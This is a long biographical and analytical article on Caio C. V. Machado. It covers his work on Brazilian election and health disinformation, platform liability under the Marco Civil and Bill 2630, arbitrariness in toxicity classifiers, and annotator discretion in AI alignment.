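# Caio C. V. Machado: career, research and views on AI governance

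## Legal training, Instituto Vero and present posts

Caio C. V. Machado, who also publishes as Caio Vieira Machado, is a Brazilian lawyer and social scientist who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). As of late 2026, he is a research fellow at Harvard University and a senior associate at The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy with governments and international bodies. He now studies AI incidents, which are events, or patterns of events, in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. He previously studied false information about elections and health in Brazil, and the arbitrary results that automated systems can produce when they decide individual cases. He also co-founded and led Instituto Vero, a Brazilian nonprofit concerned with digital rights and disinformation. He wrote most of his papers with others, so the evidence for his own views has to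 come from what he has written alone or said in interviews.

### Education and early research

Machado has a law degree from the University of São Paulo (USP) and master's degrees from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and Oxford. The Paris degree was in digital law and the Oxford one in social sciences, according to *Caio Machado*, a short profile by the American think tank New America. The Oxford law faculty's profile, also titled *Caio Machado*, lists the Oxford degree only as a Master of Science. Neither profile names the department where he took it. He did research at the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's social science department for the study of the internet, so he may have studied there too, but the research alone doesn't establish that.

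His early research posts were mostly short attachments to research groups. The University of Oxford's profile lists the Digital Ethics Lab, the Computational Propaganda Project and the UnBias project. He was also a Google Public Policy Fellow at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), and he collaborated with two Brazilian research centres, the Center for the Analysis of Liberty and Authoritarianism (LAUT) and USP's public health centre CEPEDISA. He also consulted on data protection, disinformation, AI and health technology. The profile gives no dates for these posts, so their order is uncertain.

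Machado was affiliated with two separate parts of Oxford. The Computational Propaganda Project, which studied the use of automation and platform data to spread misleading political content, belonged to the Internet Institute. His doctorate was in socio-legal studies, which is part of the law faculty. He wrote it as a member of Wolfson College, and he still gave the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies as his affiliation on a 2024 paper.

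He has since finished that doctorate and a second one at USP. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, his Oxford thesis was on scientific disinformation and health governance, and his USP thesis was on AI as "adjudicatory infrastructure", meaning AI as part of the system that decides cases. His Oxford research overlapped with his years at Instituto Vero. New America describes him as the institute's executive director and a doctoral candidate at the same time.

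### Instituto Vero

The institute's full name is Instituto Vero de Pesquisa e Educação em Comunicação Digital, roughly the Vero Institute for Research and Education in Digital Communication. A group of researchers and "digital communicators" founded it in 2021, according to its own account, reproduced under *Descodificado* in Reletter's newsletter directory.

The best known of the communicators was Felipe Neto, a YouTuber from Rio de Janeiro who had more than 46 million subscribers in 2024 and was by then a prominent opponent of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Two biographies from that year, ISOJ's *Felipe Neto* (a speaker page for a journalism conference in Texas) and Flip's *Felipe Neto* (from a Brazilian literary festival), credit him with founding the institute and mention nobody else. The Berkman Klein Center lists Machado as a co-founder and does not mention Neto. These accounts are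 compatible, since speaker biographies rarely list a person's partners and an institute of researchers and communicators would have needed at least one of each. Machado was therefore a co-founder, and Neto was the institute's public face.

Instituto Vero's purpose was media education and work against disinformation. In research, *disinformation* has a narrower sense than in everyday speech. It means false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while *misinformation* is the same content spread without that intent. A relative who forwards a bogus cure in good faith is spreading misinformation, but the person who invented the cure to sell it was spreading disinformation. Teaching people to check what they read may help with both, but punishing the sender makes sense only for disinformation. Legislators face this distinction whenever they try to write a definition.

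There is little public record of what the institute did. Its best documented product is *Descodificado*, a free newsletter on Brazilian politics for people who earn their living online. The directory Reletter counts 171 issues, and the newest it lists date from about mid-2024. They cover the federal government's plan to invest 23 billion reais in AI by 2028, a dispute between the data protection authority and Meta over the company's privacy policy, and another delay to the Senate's vote on a general AI law. So the institute was following AI regulation by then, although it is not clear that Machado was still in charge.

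The other documented activity is a partnership with Brazil's electoral courts. Vero joined their programme against disinformation on 23 September 2021 and is the 68th organisation on Justiça Eleitoral's (2023) partner list. The programme dealt with false claims about voting machines, the electoral process and the courts that run it, and with content promoting a coup. Other procedures covered ordinary lies about candidates. The Superior Electoral Court's *Permanent Action Program Against Disinformation in the Electoral Court* (2024), a report on the 2022 elections, describes the work as putting out verified information, training people, and monitoring social media for coordinated falsehoods. The court's WhatsApp chatbot exchanged about 177 million messages with users between April and December 2022, and its alert system took in 43,559 reports of irregularities. These totals are for the whole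 programme and don't measure Vero's share, since 162 partners contributed, among them fact-checkers, universities, churches and the platforms themselves.

*The Rise of the Censorship Industrial Complex in Brazil*, a polemic against the court's allies, says that Vero sponsored a course in 2020 at which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab taught the court's staff to identify disinformation. The lab joined the programme in October 2020, but Vero joined eleven months later and dates its own founding to 2021. The year at least looks wrong, and the claim needs better evidence.

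Machado no longer leads the institute. An undated New America profile lists him as the institute's executive director, but his Berkman Klein Center profile, which mentions work from May 2026, describes his leadership in the past tense. Neither profile gives a date for the change or names a successor.

### Platform rules and the hearings in Congress

While he ran Vero, Machado took part in public hearings at the Brazilian Congress on Bill 2630/2020, which concerns the duties of platforms, a reform of the electoral code, and a reform of the National Security Law. The source is his own statement in IPIE's *Caio Vieira Machado*, a disclosure page of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies online information. He gives the hearings as an example of his policy outreach, and they show that he had access to legislators. He does not say when they took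 place or what he argued, so his position on specific clauses is unclear from this source.

The issue at stake in the first of those hearings is much clearer, but explaining it requires two more terms. *Content moderation* is deciding whether to keep, limit or remove what users post, whether people or software do it. *Platform liability* is the set of rules on when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post. Liability drives moderation because a company that must pay for every unlawful post it leaves up has good reason to delete anything doubtful, while a company that is never liable can leave posts unchecked without legal penalty.

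In 2021 Brazilian law tended to favour the platforms. The governing statute was the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, which Congress passed after a long public consultation. The legal scholar Artur Pericles L. Monteiro explains in *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* that article 19 made a platform liable for a user's post only if it failed to obey a court order to take the post down. The order had to identify the material precisely, which the Superior Court of Justice interpreted as requiring the exact web address. Someone defamed in a post therefore had to go to a judge first and could not sue the company just for ignoring a complaint.

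The drafters did this because, under earlier case law, a platform risked damages as soon as it ignored a complaint, and reformers thought this encouraged companies to remove whatever anybody complained about. The statute kept a notice rule for intimate images published without consent, where a request from the victim is enough. Copyright stayed under an older law because rights holders had lobbied hard enough to block the whole bill. Child sexual abuse material had separate rules in criminal law, which also worked by notice.

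Elections strained this arrangement. Ten days before the presidential runoff of October 2022, the Superior Electoral Court cut the time platforms had to obey its removal orders from twenty-four hours to two. According to Monteiro, the resolution also set fines of up to 150,000 reais, let the court's president order the removal of copies of content already ruled illegal without waiting for a request, and allowed the suspension of a platform for up to a day if it repeatedly disobeyed. The court could also act against accounts engaged in the "systematic generation of disinformation", which it defined as the persistent publication of false or decontextualised information. That wording does not mention intent, so it also covers what researchers define as misinformation, and could apply to someone who sincerely believes a false claim as easily as to a paid propagandist. By its own count, the court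 issued more than 100 rulings on serious disinformation after the resolution, but it sealed most of the files, so outsiders cannot check how it used the new powers.

Bill 2630/2020, known in Brazil as the Fake News Bill, was the main attempt to settle such questions by statute. The Senate passed it in 2020. (The news site Congresso em Foco gives the year as 2021, but a technical note from IDP (2023), a research institute in Brasília, cites the official letter that sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, and that letter has a 2020 number.) The senators had aimed mainly at people who write and spread false news. The text grew in the Chamber. A working group revised it in the second half of 2021, and by April 2023 there were 37 floor amendments, a 59-article substitute from the federal government and a 66-article version from the bill's rapporteur, Orlando Silva.

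The Chamber scheduled a vote on the bill for 2 May 2023 but postponed it. In June 2024 its president, Arthur Lira, created a new working group to draft another report. Congresso em Foco noted that two of the deputies he appointed were under investigation in the Supreme Court's fake news inquiry. The Chamber did not vote on the bill that year.

A challenge to article 19 had been before the Supreme Court since 2017, and at the end of 2023 Monteiro reported that the justices were widely expected to reduce the companies' protection if Congress did not act first. Congress had still not passed the bill on which Machado had spoken when, in June 2025, the court held the article partly unconstitutional and made platforms liable for much unlawful content once they receive a notice.

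The other two proposals concerned the National Security Law and the electoral code. Congress repealed the National Security Law, which dated from the military dictatorship, in 2021. *Como enfrentar o ódio* (Neto, 2024), a memoir of the political fights of those years, includes a chapter on the repeal. The Chamber passed a new electoral code in the same year and sent it to the Senate, which was still debating it in 2025.

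### Funding and the question of conflict of interest

Machado writes in the same statement to IPIE that Vero had grants over the preceding five years from the Open Society Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Serrapilheira (a private Brazilian fund for science), the International Center for Journalists, Google, Meta and TikTok.

Funding from the last three is a problem for an institute that works on platform rules. Bill 2630 would have put new duties on these companies. They opposed it, as did deputies of the right-wing Liberal Party, who had first met the companies to demand the return of deleted pages. When an institute's director speaks to Congress about such a bill while the companies help pay for its work, the institute has a conflict of interest because it could lose funding by displeasing them. This is true whether or not the money ever influenced what it published.

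How serious the conflict was depends on facts that the disclosure leaves out. It gives no amounts, so Google's grant could have been most of the budget or a small part of it. It does not specify whether the companies paid for particular projects, such as media education, which they tend to like, or for the institute's general running costs. It also does not mention any rule to keep funders from influencing policy positions, or whether he told the legislators about the grants when he spoke to them. Company money is also hard to separate from other money. According to a report by the Superior Electoral Court, the International Center for Journalists ran an election programme in Brazil called Jogo Limpo with support from YouTube, which Google owns. It is not known whether Vero's grant came through that programme.

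Some things count in Machado's favour. He named the companies himself on a public page, next to the list of hearings, so readers can connect the two. The institute's newsletter reported on the regulator's action against Meta. He also later took a public position that technology companies would not pay for. In CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview of 27 November, he argues that voluntary commitments fail to secure long-term accountability and that companies need legal requirements. The interview is weaker evidence than it may look, because it is mostly about OpenAI, which is not among the funders he listed, and he gave it after he had left the institute's leadership. A record of what he told Congress about Bill 2630 would be stronger evidence than all of this.

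### Posts in 2026

Machado is Senior Associate in Global AI Governance at The Future Society. He leads its work on the response to severe AI incidents and, according to the Berkman Klein Center, works with governments, national AI safety institutes, UNESCO and the OECD. The Future Society campaigns for common formats for reporting incidents, secure channels for sharing information about them, early warning and a coordinated response across borders. It also helps governments, mainly those of middle powers, write rules for powerful AI systems. This work is close to platform regulation for a lawyer from Brazil, which regulates products that companies mostly build elsewhere.

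Sources describe his position at Harvard in two ways. The Berkman Klein Center, the university's internet centre, calls him a "BKC Affiliate" in *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), its 14 May notice announcing a report he co-wrote for The Future Society. Six months later CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, described him as a research fellow at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. He may well hold both positions, since the centre's profile of him mentions that he and colleagues at the engineering school tested large language models for arbitrary decisions. Neither the notice nor CIVICUS gives a starting date.

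## Studies of election and health disinformation in Brazil

Machado's early papers study *computational propaganda*, the use of automation to spread misleading political content. A campaign can run fake accounts that repeat its slogans, or pay a company to send messages in bulk to lists of phone numbers. Researchers call an account a *bot* if software runs it entirely, and a *cyborg* if its human owner uses software to post faster or more often. The same techniques can spread honest messages, so evidence of automation alone does not show that anyone was misled.

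The Oxford project named after the term was a team of social and information scientists with a grant from the European Research Council. The team sorted the news that people shared before elections into similar categories in each country. Before Brazil, it had covered six elections in five Western democracies, as well as several Latin American countries. Machado was then both a researcher at the Internet Institute and a student in its master's program in the social science of the internet.

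### What Brazilians shared on Twitter

On 5 October 2018, two days before the first round of the presidential election, the project published *News and Political Information Consumption in Brazil* (Machado, Kira et al., 2018), a short memo about Twitter. It examined which candidates dominated the conversation, what kinds of sources people linked to, and who spread "junk news". Machado, Kira and colleagues collected about 1.43 million tweets from 204,097 accounts between 19 and 28 August, using hashtags and account names tied to the parties and candidates. They classified the sources that users linked to at least five times.

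The team rated publishers, not individual articles. It classed a publisher as junk news if it met at least three of five criteria: it ignored professional standards such as printing corrections, wrote in an inflammatory style, relied on false claims or conspiracy theories, was heavily biased, or imitated the look of real news outlets. The coders mostly agreed, scoring 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

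Of 68,409 links, 781 (1.1%) led to junk news. Professional news made up 20.5%, and material from parties, candidates, governments and experts made up 30.7%. The researchers found that professional political content outweighed junk by more than in any other election they had studied. But most of that content came from parties and candidates, whose own pages counted as professional whether or not they were accurate. Another 14% of links went to videos and images and about 16% to other social media, and those categories don't measure accuracy. The true share of misleading content could therefore be well above 1.1%.

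Bolsonaro's hashtags had 45% of the traffic, compared with a combined 34% for those of former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whom the electoral court barred from running, and his replacement, Fernando Haddad. But Lula and Haddad's hashtags had 47% of the tweets from accounts that posted at least fifty times in a day. Posting that often is a weak sign of automation, since an enthusiast can do it by hand.

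In a second sample, which ran to 21 September, Bolsonaro's supporters linked to 81% of the known junk sources, and Lula and Haddad's supporters linked to 54%. But Lula and Haddad's supporters posted 65% of all links to these sources, compared with 27% for Bolsonaro's supporters. The two groups were similar in size, so Lula and Haddad's supporters shared junk news more often, but from fewer sites.

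Twitter gave researchers at most 1% of its public traffic and did not disclose how it chose the sample. In a survey of urban Brazilians, only 14% used Twitter for news. Machado and colleagues suggest that these users knew more about politics than most people, and that a study of WhatsApp might have had different results.

### Open groups on WhatsApp

WhatsApp had about 120 million users in Brazil in 2018, but outsiders cannot search its messages as they can tweets. Researchers can study groups whose administrators have published an invitation link, because anyone who clicks the link becomes a member and can export the group's messages.

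Machado used this method in a study with Marco Konopacki, a political scientist at ITS Rio, between the two rounds of the election. ITS Rio's *Poder Computacional* (2018) examined whether software was sending some of the groups' messages and whether the groups were coordinated. Machado and Konopacki gathered links to groups from party and candidate pages, search engines and online lists, then added groups that members advertised inside the ones they were already watching. They kept the 110 groups that talked about the campaign, which gave them 26,487 messages from 17 to 23 October.

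The ten most active accounts averaged 229 messages each, compared with about 10 for all users. Eight of the ten showed no name and used an impersonal photo. They mostly forwarded media files and wrote little or nothing themselves, and one sent nine messages in ten seconds. Machado and Konopacki concluded that these accounts were very probably bots or cyborgs. They may be right, but a busy volunteer could produce similar figures. The most active account sent 360 messages in the week, about 51 a day, and a person forwarding a batch of pictures together could send nine in ten seconds.

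Their evidence of coordination is better. The four administrators of one group also ran 17 others that supported the same candidate, which takes some organisation. The overlap in ordinary members is harder to interpret. The sample had 223 pairs of groups with more than ten members in common, but the researchers found some groups through advertisements in others, and such groups are more likely to share members. They also warn readers not to compare candidates, because the sample has more groups for whichever side published more links.

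Machado, Kira and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of Misinformation in WhatsApp groups*, concentrated on content. The team collected 298,892 messages from 130 public groups before the two rounds of the election. They sorted links by type of source, with a category for junk news much like the one in the Twitter memo. They devised a second scheme for a sample of 200 videos and images, because files passed from phone to phone have no publisher to rate. Even if the team drew this sample at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

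According to a master's dissertation at Swansea University on the same election, which its author summarised for Poynter (2019), an American journalism institute, up to four in ten viral WhatsApp messages contained information that fact-checkers had found to be false. This is far above the 1.1% for Twitter, but the two figures measure different things, since the dissertation's figure is for messages that had already spread widely, while the Twitter figure is for links of all kinds to publishers with a bad record.

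These figures cover public political groups, not WhatsApp as a whole. People who join such groups through a public link are already interested in politics and usually support a side, whereas many people use the app mainly to talk to relatives and colleagues. The data may therefore overstate how much political falsehood the average user received. They may also miss the worst falsehoods, since anyone spreading a libel has good reason to prefer a closed group. Researchers can't correct the sample by weighting it, as pollsters do, because that requires knowing the makeup of the whole population, and nobody outside the company knows that for private messages.

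### Coronavirus claims on YouTube

Machado's next large study, *Ciência Contaminada* ("Contaminated Science") (Machado, Dourado and colleagues, 2020), investigated where misleading claims about the coronavirus circulated on YouTube and what interests were behind them. LAUT and two partner centres released the report in May 2020. Machado wrote it with two communication researchers and a doctor who is also a lawyer.

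The team searched YouTube for "coronavírus" once for each day from 1 February to 17 March 2020 and obtained 11,546 videos with 486 million views. They recorded which of these videos YouTube recommended to people watching the others. They used an algorithm to group videos with frequent recommendations between them, and compared the words in the videos, descriptions and comments to check that each group had its own subject. Nine groups held 74% of the videos, and the team examined four of those groups closely.

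One network, with 26.5 million views, promoted conspiracy theories, chiefly that China had made the virus as a weapon. A religious network with over 11 million views presented the pandemic as a biblical plague. Channels that warned of a weapon or a plague also tended to claim that the disease was no worse than flu. A network of doctors, or people who said they were doctors, had more than 35 million views. Of its videos with over 100,000 views, 30% came from speakers who were also selling something, such as vitamins or courses on immunity. One doctor told viewers that they could safely hug an infected person if their immune systems were working well. The remaining network was mostly news, and about 95% of its most-watched videos came from established media or gave scientific information.

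The report puts the doctors' network at 18.5% of all views of Covid videos, but the network's 35 million views are only about 7% of 486 million. The 18.5% figure and the percentage given for the conspiracy network both imply a total of about 190 million, so the report probably based its percentages on a smaller set of videos. The counts also cover every video in a network, including the sound advice that some of the doctors gave alongside their sales talk.

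False health claims do harm by changing how people behave. In early 2020 there was no vaccine or proven drug for COVID-19, so slowing its spread depended on people keeping apart and washing their hands. Machado and colleagues argue that videos playing down the disease weakened the only measures that worked. False election claims do harm by changing votes or leading people to reject the result, and they have to take effect by a fixed date. They are also often easier to check, because officials can compare a claim about a vote count with the record. Researchers have to judge health claims against a scientific consensus, which can change quickly when a disease is new.

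Brazilian law also treats election and health disinformation differently. Elections have their own court, which can order removals quickly, and a candidate harmed by a lie has a strong reason to complain. A false cure may have no identifiable victim to seek the court order that article 19 then required. The penal code punishes people who advertise secret or infallible cures, and medical councils can discipline doctors. Neither rule covers a pastor who tells followers that the reaction to the pandemic is hysteria.

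Machado pursued this subject in his Oxford doctorate on scientific disinformation and health governance. According to New America, he was researching anti-scientific disinformation in Brazil during the pandemic. The word "governance" suggests that the thesis also covered the institutions that had to respond to the videos. The YouTube report was meant to describe the problem and left solutions for later.

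### Misleading messages from sincere senders

Disinformation and misinformation are easier to define than to tell apart in real messages. Burgos reports in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* that the typical misleading message of 2018 was a real picture of voting machines, presented out of context as evidence of fraud against Bolsonaro. Suppose a woman who believes this message forwards it to her family. Because she means well, her message is misinformation, while the original was disinformation, even though the two are identical.

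A researcher cannot tell from the messages alone whether someone spread false content deliberately or by accident. Machado's teams handled this in different ways. The Twitter memo attributes intent to the publisher, defining junk news sources as those that deliberately mislead. That method would miss a voting-machine picture shared without a link. The YouTube report does not require intent, and notes that the Portuguese word *desinformação* covers both accidental and deliberate spreading. It also includes content that is distorted or out of context without being false.

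The broader definition is better for counting, because the family is misled whatever the sender believed, but it would be a bad basis for punishment. The electoral court's rules for 2018 denied free-speech protection to the *deliberate* circulation of untrue information, so the woman's sincerity would have protected her. The person who started the message could at least have argued that the picture was real. The court's 2022 resolution also covered information taken out of context, which removed that defence.

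### Effects on votes and behaviour

All these studies count what people posted or could have watched. None measures whether anyone changed their vote or ignored medical advice as a result, and people who join a partisan group have often already made up their minds. The authors mostly accept these limits. ITS Rio leaves open whether automation decided any campaign, and the YouTube report explicitly makes no claim that the videos affected behaviour.

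Machado was less guarded after the election. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he presented Bolsonaro's rise as an example of how much digital platforms matter to a successful campaign. The headline, which may be the editors' work, credits WhatsApp with helping Bolsonaro win, but Machado's data do not show that it did.

Later research gives the stronger claim little support. In a two-wave survey during the 2022 elections, people who took part in political groups on messaging apps were more likely to believe electoral misinformation, but people inclined to believe it may also be more likely to join. An experiment can separate these explanations. For CSMaP's *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, researchers at New York University recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election and had some of them stop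 viewing images, videos and audio on the app. Those users saw fewer false rumours, but they did not become measurably less polarised or better at telling true rumours from false ones. A few weeks may be too short to undo the effects of years of messages, but the result makes it harder to believe that false messages late in a campaign change many minds.

The evidence of an effect on health behaviour is somewhat better. The YouTube report cites a 2020 paper in which Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata found that Bolsonaro's speeches against isolation reduced social distancing, mainly among people who had voted for him. But most of the channels in the YouTube study lacked a president's authority and audience, so the finding does not directly apply to them.

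### AI-made content

Machado's election studies predate cheap generative AI. The suspicious accounts of 2018 mostly passed on existing files, whereas a campaign can now produce a fake recording of an opponent in minutes. Before the 2024 municipal elections, the electoral court banned deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) from campaigns and required labels on other AI-made material. The ban reflects official concern, but neither it nor the studies from 2018 and 2020 show how much such content voters saw in 2024 or in the general election of October 2026. Anyone who tries to measure this on WhatsApp will face the same obstacles as before, because a cloned voice in an audio message has no publisher to rate and most of the groups where people might forward it are closed.

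## Arbitrary decisions in content moderation and AI alignment

Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they use software to find the ones that may break the rules. At Harvard, Machado worked with engineers and a physicist to study whether such software produces consistent results. They examined *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when models that are equally accurate on average give conflicting answers on the same case.

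### Equal accuracy, different answers

A classifier learns to moderate content from posts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The order of the training examples and the starting values of some of its parameters are random, and depend on a number called the *random seed*. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Suppose a company trains three classifiers that differ only in their seeds and tests them on ten posts. All three judge the first six posts correctly but disagree on the rest:

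| Post | Correct decision | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Keep | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| 8 | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| 9 | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| 10 | Remove | Remove | Remove | Keep |

Each classifier gets eight posts out of ten right, so the company can't choose between them on accuracy. But whether four of the posts stay up depends on which classifier it chooses, because at least one would remove each of them and at least one would keep it. The Harvard team calls the share of such posts, here 4/10 or 40%, *arbitrariness*, because the outcome depends on an unjustified choice in building the model, in this case the seed.

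The share can rise but not fall as the company trains more models, because a new model can add a conflict but can't remove one. *Pairwise disagreement* avoids this problem. It is the chance that two randomly picked models disagree on a post, averaged over all posts. Each of the four contested posts above splits the models two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree on it. The average over ten posts is (4 × 2/3)/10, or about 27%.

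### Toxicity classifiers and their seeds

Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues ran this test on real classifiers in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They compared eight popular toxicity detectors from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and took the two most accurate, both versions of the 2019 language model RoBERTa. They retrained the better one 40 times on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models that performed about as well as the published one. They did the same with the second detector, retraining it 20 times on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and keeping 16 models.

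Across four test datasets, the ToxiGen models gave conflicting decisions on 34.2% of posts and the Jigsaw models on 23.9%, which the paper summarizes as approximately 30%. The ToxiGen figure may be higher partly because it compares 35 models, while the Jigsaw figure compares 16. Any two models disagreed much less often, at 8.3% for ToxiGen and 6.9% for Jigsaw. A company that retrained its ToxiGen model once with a new seed should therefore expect about 8% of its decisions to change.

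The test posts were also unusually hard to classify. Some of the datasets consist mostly of hostility without slurs or swearing, and one, DynaHate, was written to fool classifiers. The published ToxiGen model classified only 58% of DynaHate correctly, while calling every post harmless would have scored about 56%. On WikiDetox, a large set of Wikipedia comments, arbitrariness was 26.5% for the ToxiGen models but 4.7% for the Jigsaw models, whose training data included some of those comments. A platform that trains on its own users' posts might get a figure between the two.

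The rate of conflicting decisions also varied with the group a post was about. For the ToxiGen models, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ posts and around 30% for posts hostile to women or men. For the Jigsaw models, the rate for racist posts was more than twice the rate for posts hostile to women or men. Elsewhere, the paper gives 38% for racial content and 20% for misogynist or misandrist content without specifying the models. Those figures don't exactly fit either comparison, so it is clearer which groups had higher rates than how large the differences were.

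Disagreement among the people who labelled the posts does not seem to fully explain why the models conflict. Gomez and colleagues separated posts on which every annotator agreed from posts with at least one dissenter. The models conflicted more often on the disputed posts, although the training data did not mark which posts those were. But they also conflicted on many posts that people had judged unanimously. This is the paper's most damaging result for automated moderation, although some posts in one of the two datasets had only one annotator and so counted as unanimous by default. Every post in the other dataset, WikiDetox, had at least eight annotators.

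### The legal argument

The paper bases its legal case on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Its argument about free expression has four premises.

1. Article 19 allows a restriction on speech only if the law provides for it and it is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting public order or the rights of others.
2. Whoever restricts speech must therefore be able to justify the decision by a rule.
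3. When equally good models disagree about a post only because of their seeds, the seed decides whether the post stays up.
4. A seed has no connection with any rule or aim, so it justifies nothing.

The paper concludes that such removals violate freedom of expression and fair procedure, which requires decisions that people can understand and challenge. Users cannot tell that a removal depended on the seed, because seeing this requires comparing several models. The paper also calls the removals discriminatory because some groups face more of them than others.

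The procedural claim is the strongest of these. The paper holds that the violation does not depend on whether the decision was right, just as a court would not uphold a correct verdict reached by drawing lots. The claim about expression is harder to apply when the decision was right. If a platform removes someone's unlawful threat for a bad reason, it has treated them carelessly but has not taken away any speech that the treaty protects.

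The discrimination claim needs more evidence. The datasets record whom a post is about but not who wrote it. They can therefore show that some groups get less reliable protection from abuse, but not that posts by members of those groups are removed more often. The paper does cite earlier research in which moderation software misread the language of LGBTQ communities. It also says that unequal rates would be discriminatory even if they had a clear explanation. That goes further than the UN Human Rights Committee, which accepts differences of treatment based on reasonable and objective criteria.

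### The judge who flips coins

Gomez and colleagues compare the models to equally able judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. They call the analogy imperfect, and it does exaggerate the randomness. Two judges flipping fair coins would disagree half the time, while two ToxiGen models disagree on a contested post about 24% of the time (8.3 divided by 34.2). That rate is consistent with the 14% to 86% split the paper reports, in which about five of the 35 models typically oppose the other 30.

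The analogy also gets the timing of chance wrong. In a classifier of this kind, chance enters when the company picks a seed. Once trained, the classifier gives the same post the same answer every time, whereas a judge with a coin could convict one defendant and acquit another on identical facts. A closer comparison is a court that assigns each case by lot to one of several competent judges. Many courts do this, and people generally think it fair, even though the judge sometimes affects the result.

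That lottery is acceptable because the judge then has to give reasons and the loser can appeal. The classifiers in the study give no reasons. The paper's argument still holds, but the fault lies less in the randomness than in the lack of explanation or review to make up for it. The paper puts more weight on the randomness and calls it the source of the violation.

### Objections and replies

Human moderators are inconsistent too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, found that a language model's predictions matched the decisions of experienced moderators more often than those of newer ones, which suggests that the result can depend on who handles the post. Gomez and colleagues could reply that people at least agree on the clear cases, but they did not measure people and models on the same scale. If 35 moderators each judged every post, a large share of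 the posts would probably have at least two moderators who disagreed.

The paper acknowledges that human rights treaties bind states, not companies. It argues that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act pass some of these duties on to platforms, and that under UN principles, businesses should respect human rights. This argument is most convincing when a state orders the removal of content, as Brazil's electoral court did in 2022. The state would still be imposing the restriction even if the company used software to carry it out, and a company could hardly find every copy of a banned post within hours without software.

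Multiplicity can also be useful, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the one that treats groups most equally or is easiest to explain, as other researchers have proposed. This fits the paper's argument, since the developer would have a reason for the choice instead of leaving it to a random seed. But the developer has to train and compare several models first, and the chosen model will still remove some posts that another acceptable model would have kept.

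Finally, a company can let several models vote. If each model has a 14% chance of giving the minority answer on a post, a panel of five will return that answer only about 2% of the time. Voting helps less on posts that divide the models evenly, but it identifies those posts so the company can send them to a person. Machado and his co-authors recommend such panels, along with human appeal and review, in a 2024 brief for the G20 governments, published by T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks. They concede that people may not be able to review everything when a system handles huge volumes in real time. A reviewer who sees the model's score may also simply follow it. Research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether reviewers do this, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions.

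### Discretion in AI alignment

Machado's second paper with the Harvard group, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), is about training chatbots rather than removing posts. *Alignment* means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and principles. Developers commonly ask annotators, who may be people or other models, which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to produce the preferred kind. The paper examines how much freedom annotators have in making that choice.

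They call that freedom *discretion*, a term from legal theory. Suppose a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. One answer lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, and another kindly suggests seeing a doctor. The first may inform the user better, but the second causes less anxiety. If a developer has told annotators to value both accuracy and reassurance, they still have to decide which answer to pick. Judges face the same difficulty when two legal principles conflict.

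The researchers measured discretion with 21 principles from an earlier project that had gathered them from the public. For each pair of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured, if either. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the annotator has no discretion.
- *Conflict*: principles favour different answers, so the annotator has to decide which matters more.
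- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer, so the principles cannot explain any choice.

The team applied this to two public datasets of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). Principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs. The team used those conflicts to work out how each annotator ranked the principles, much as chess ratings rank players from their wins and losses. They then counted how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from people. With 21 principles there are 210 such pairs, so a difference of 14.3% means about 30 reversals, while two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

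| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking difference from people, HH | Ranking difference from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
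| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

A *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. The reward models copied people's priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained with them did not. Llama-3's ranking differed from people's by 69.0% on HH before this training and by 71.2% afterwards. Buyl and colleagues conclude that passing human judgement from the reward model to the chatbot is an unsolved problem. They tested each chatbot by having it choose between two finished answers, though, and a small model can choose badly and still write acceptable answers.

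The figures for going against consensus are less reliable. GPT-4o's very low rate means little, because GPT-4o also defined the consensus. The human rate of 28.9% on HH has a similar problem, because people were rejecting GPT-4o's reading of principles they had never been given, and they may have had good reasons that are not on the list. The authors acknowledge the problem with GPT-4o but still compare current practice to a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have unchecked power. The evidence supports their milder recommendation that developers record how annotators resolve conflicts.

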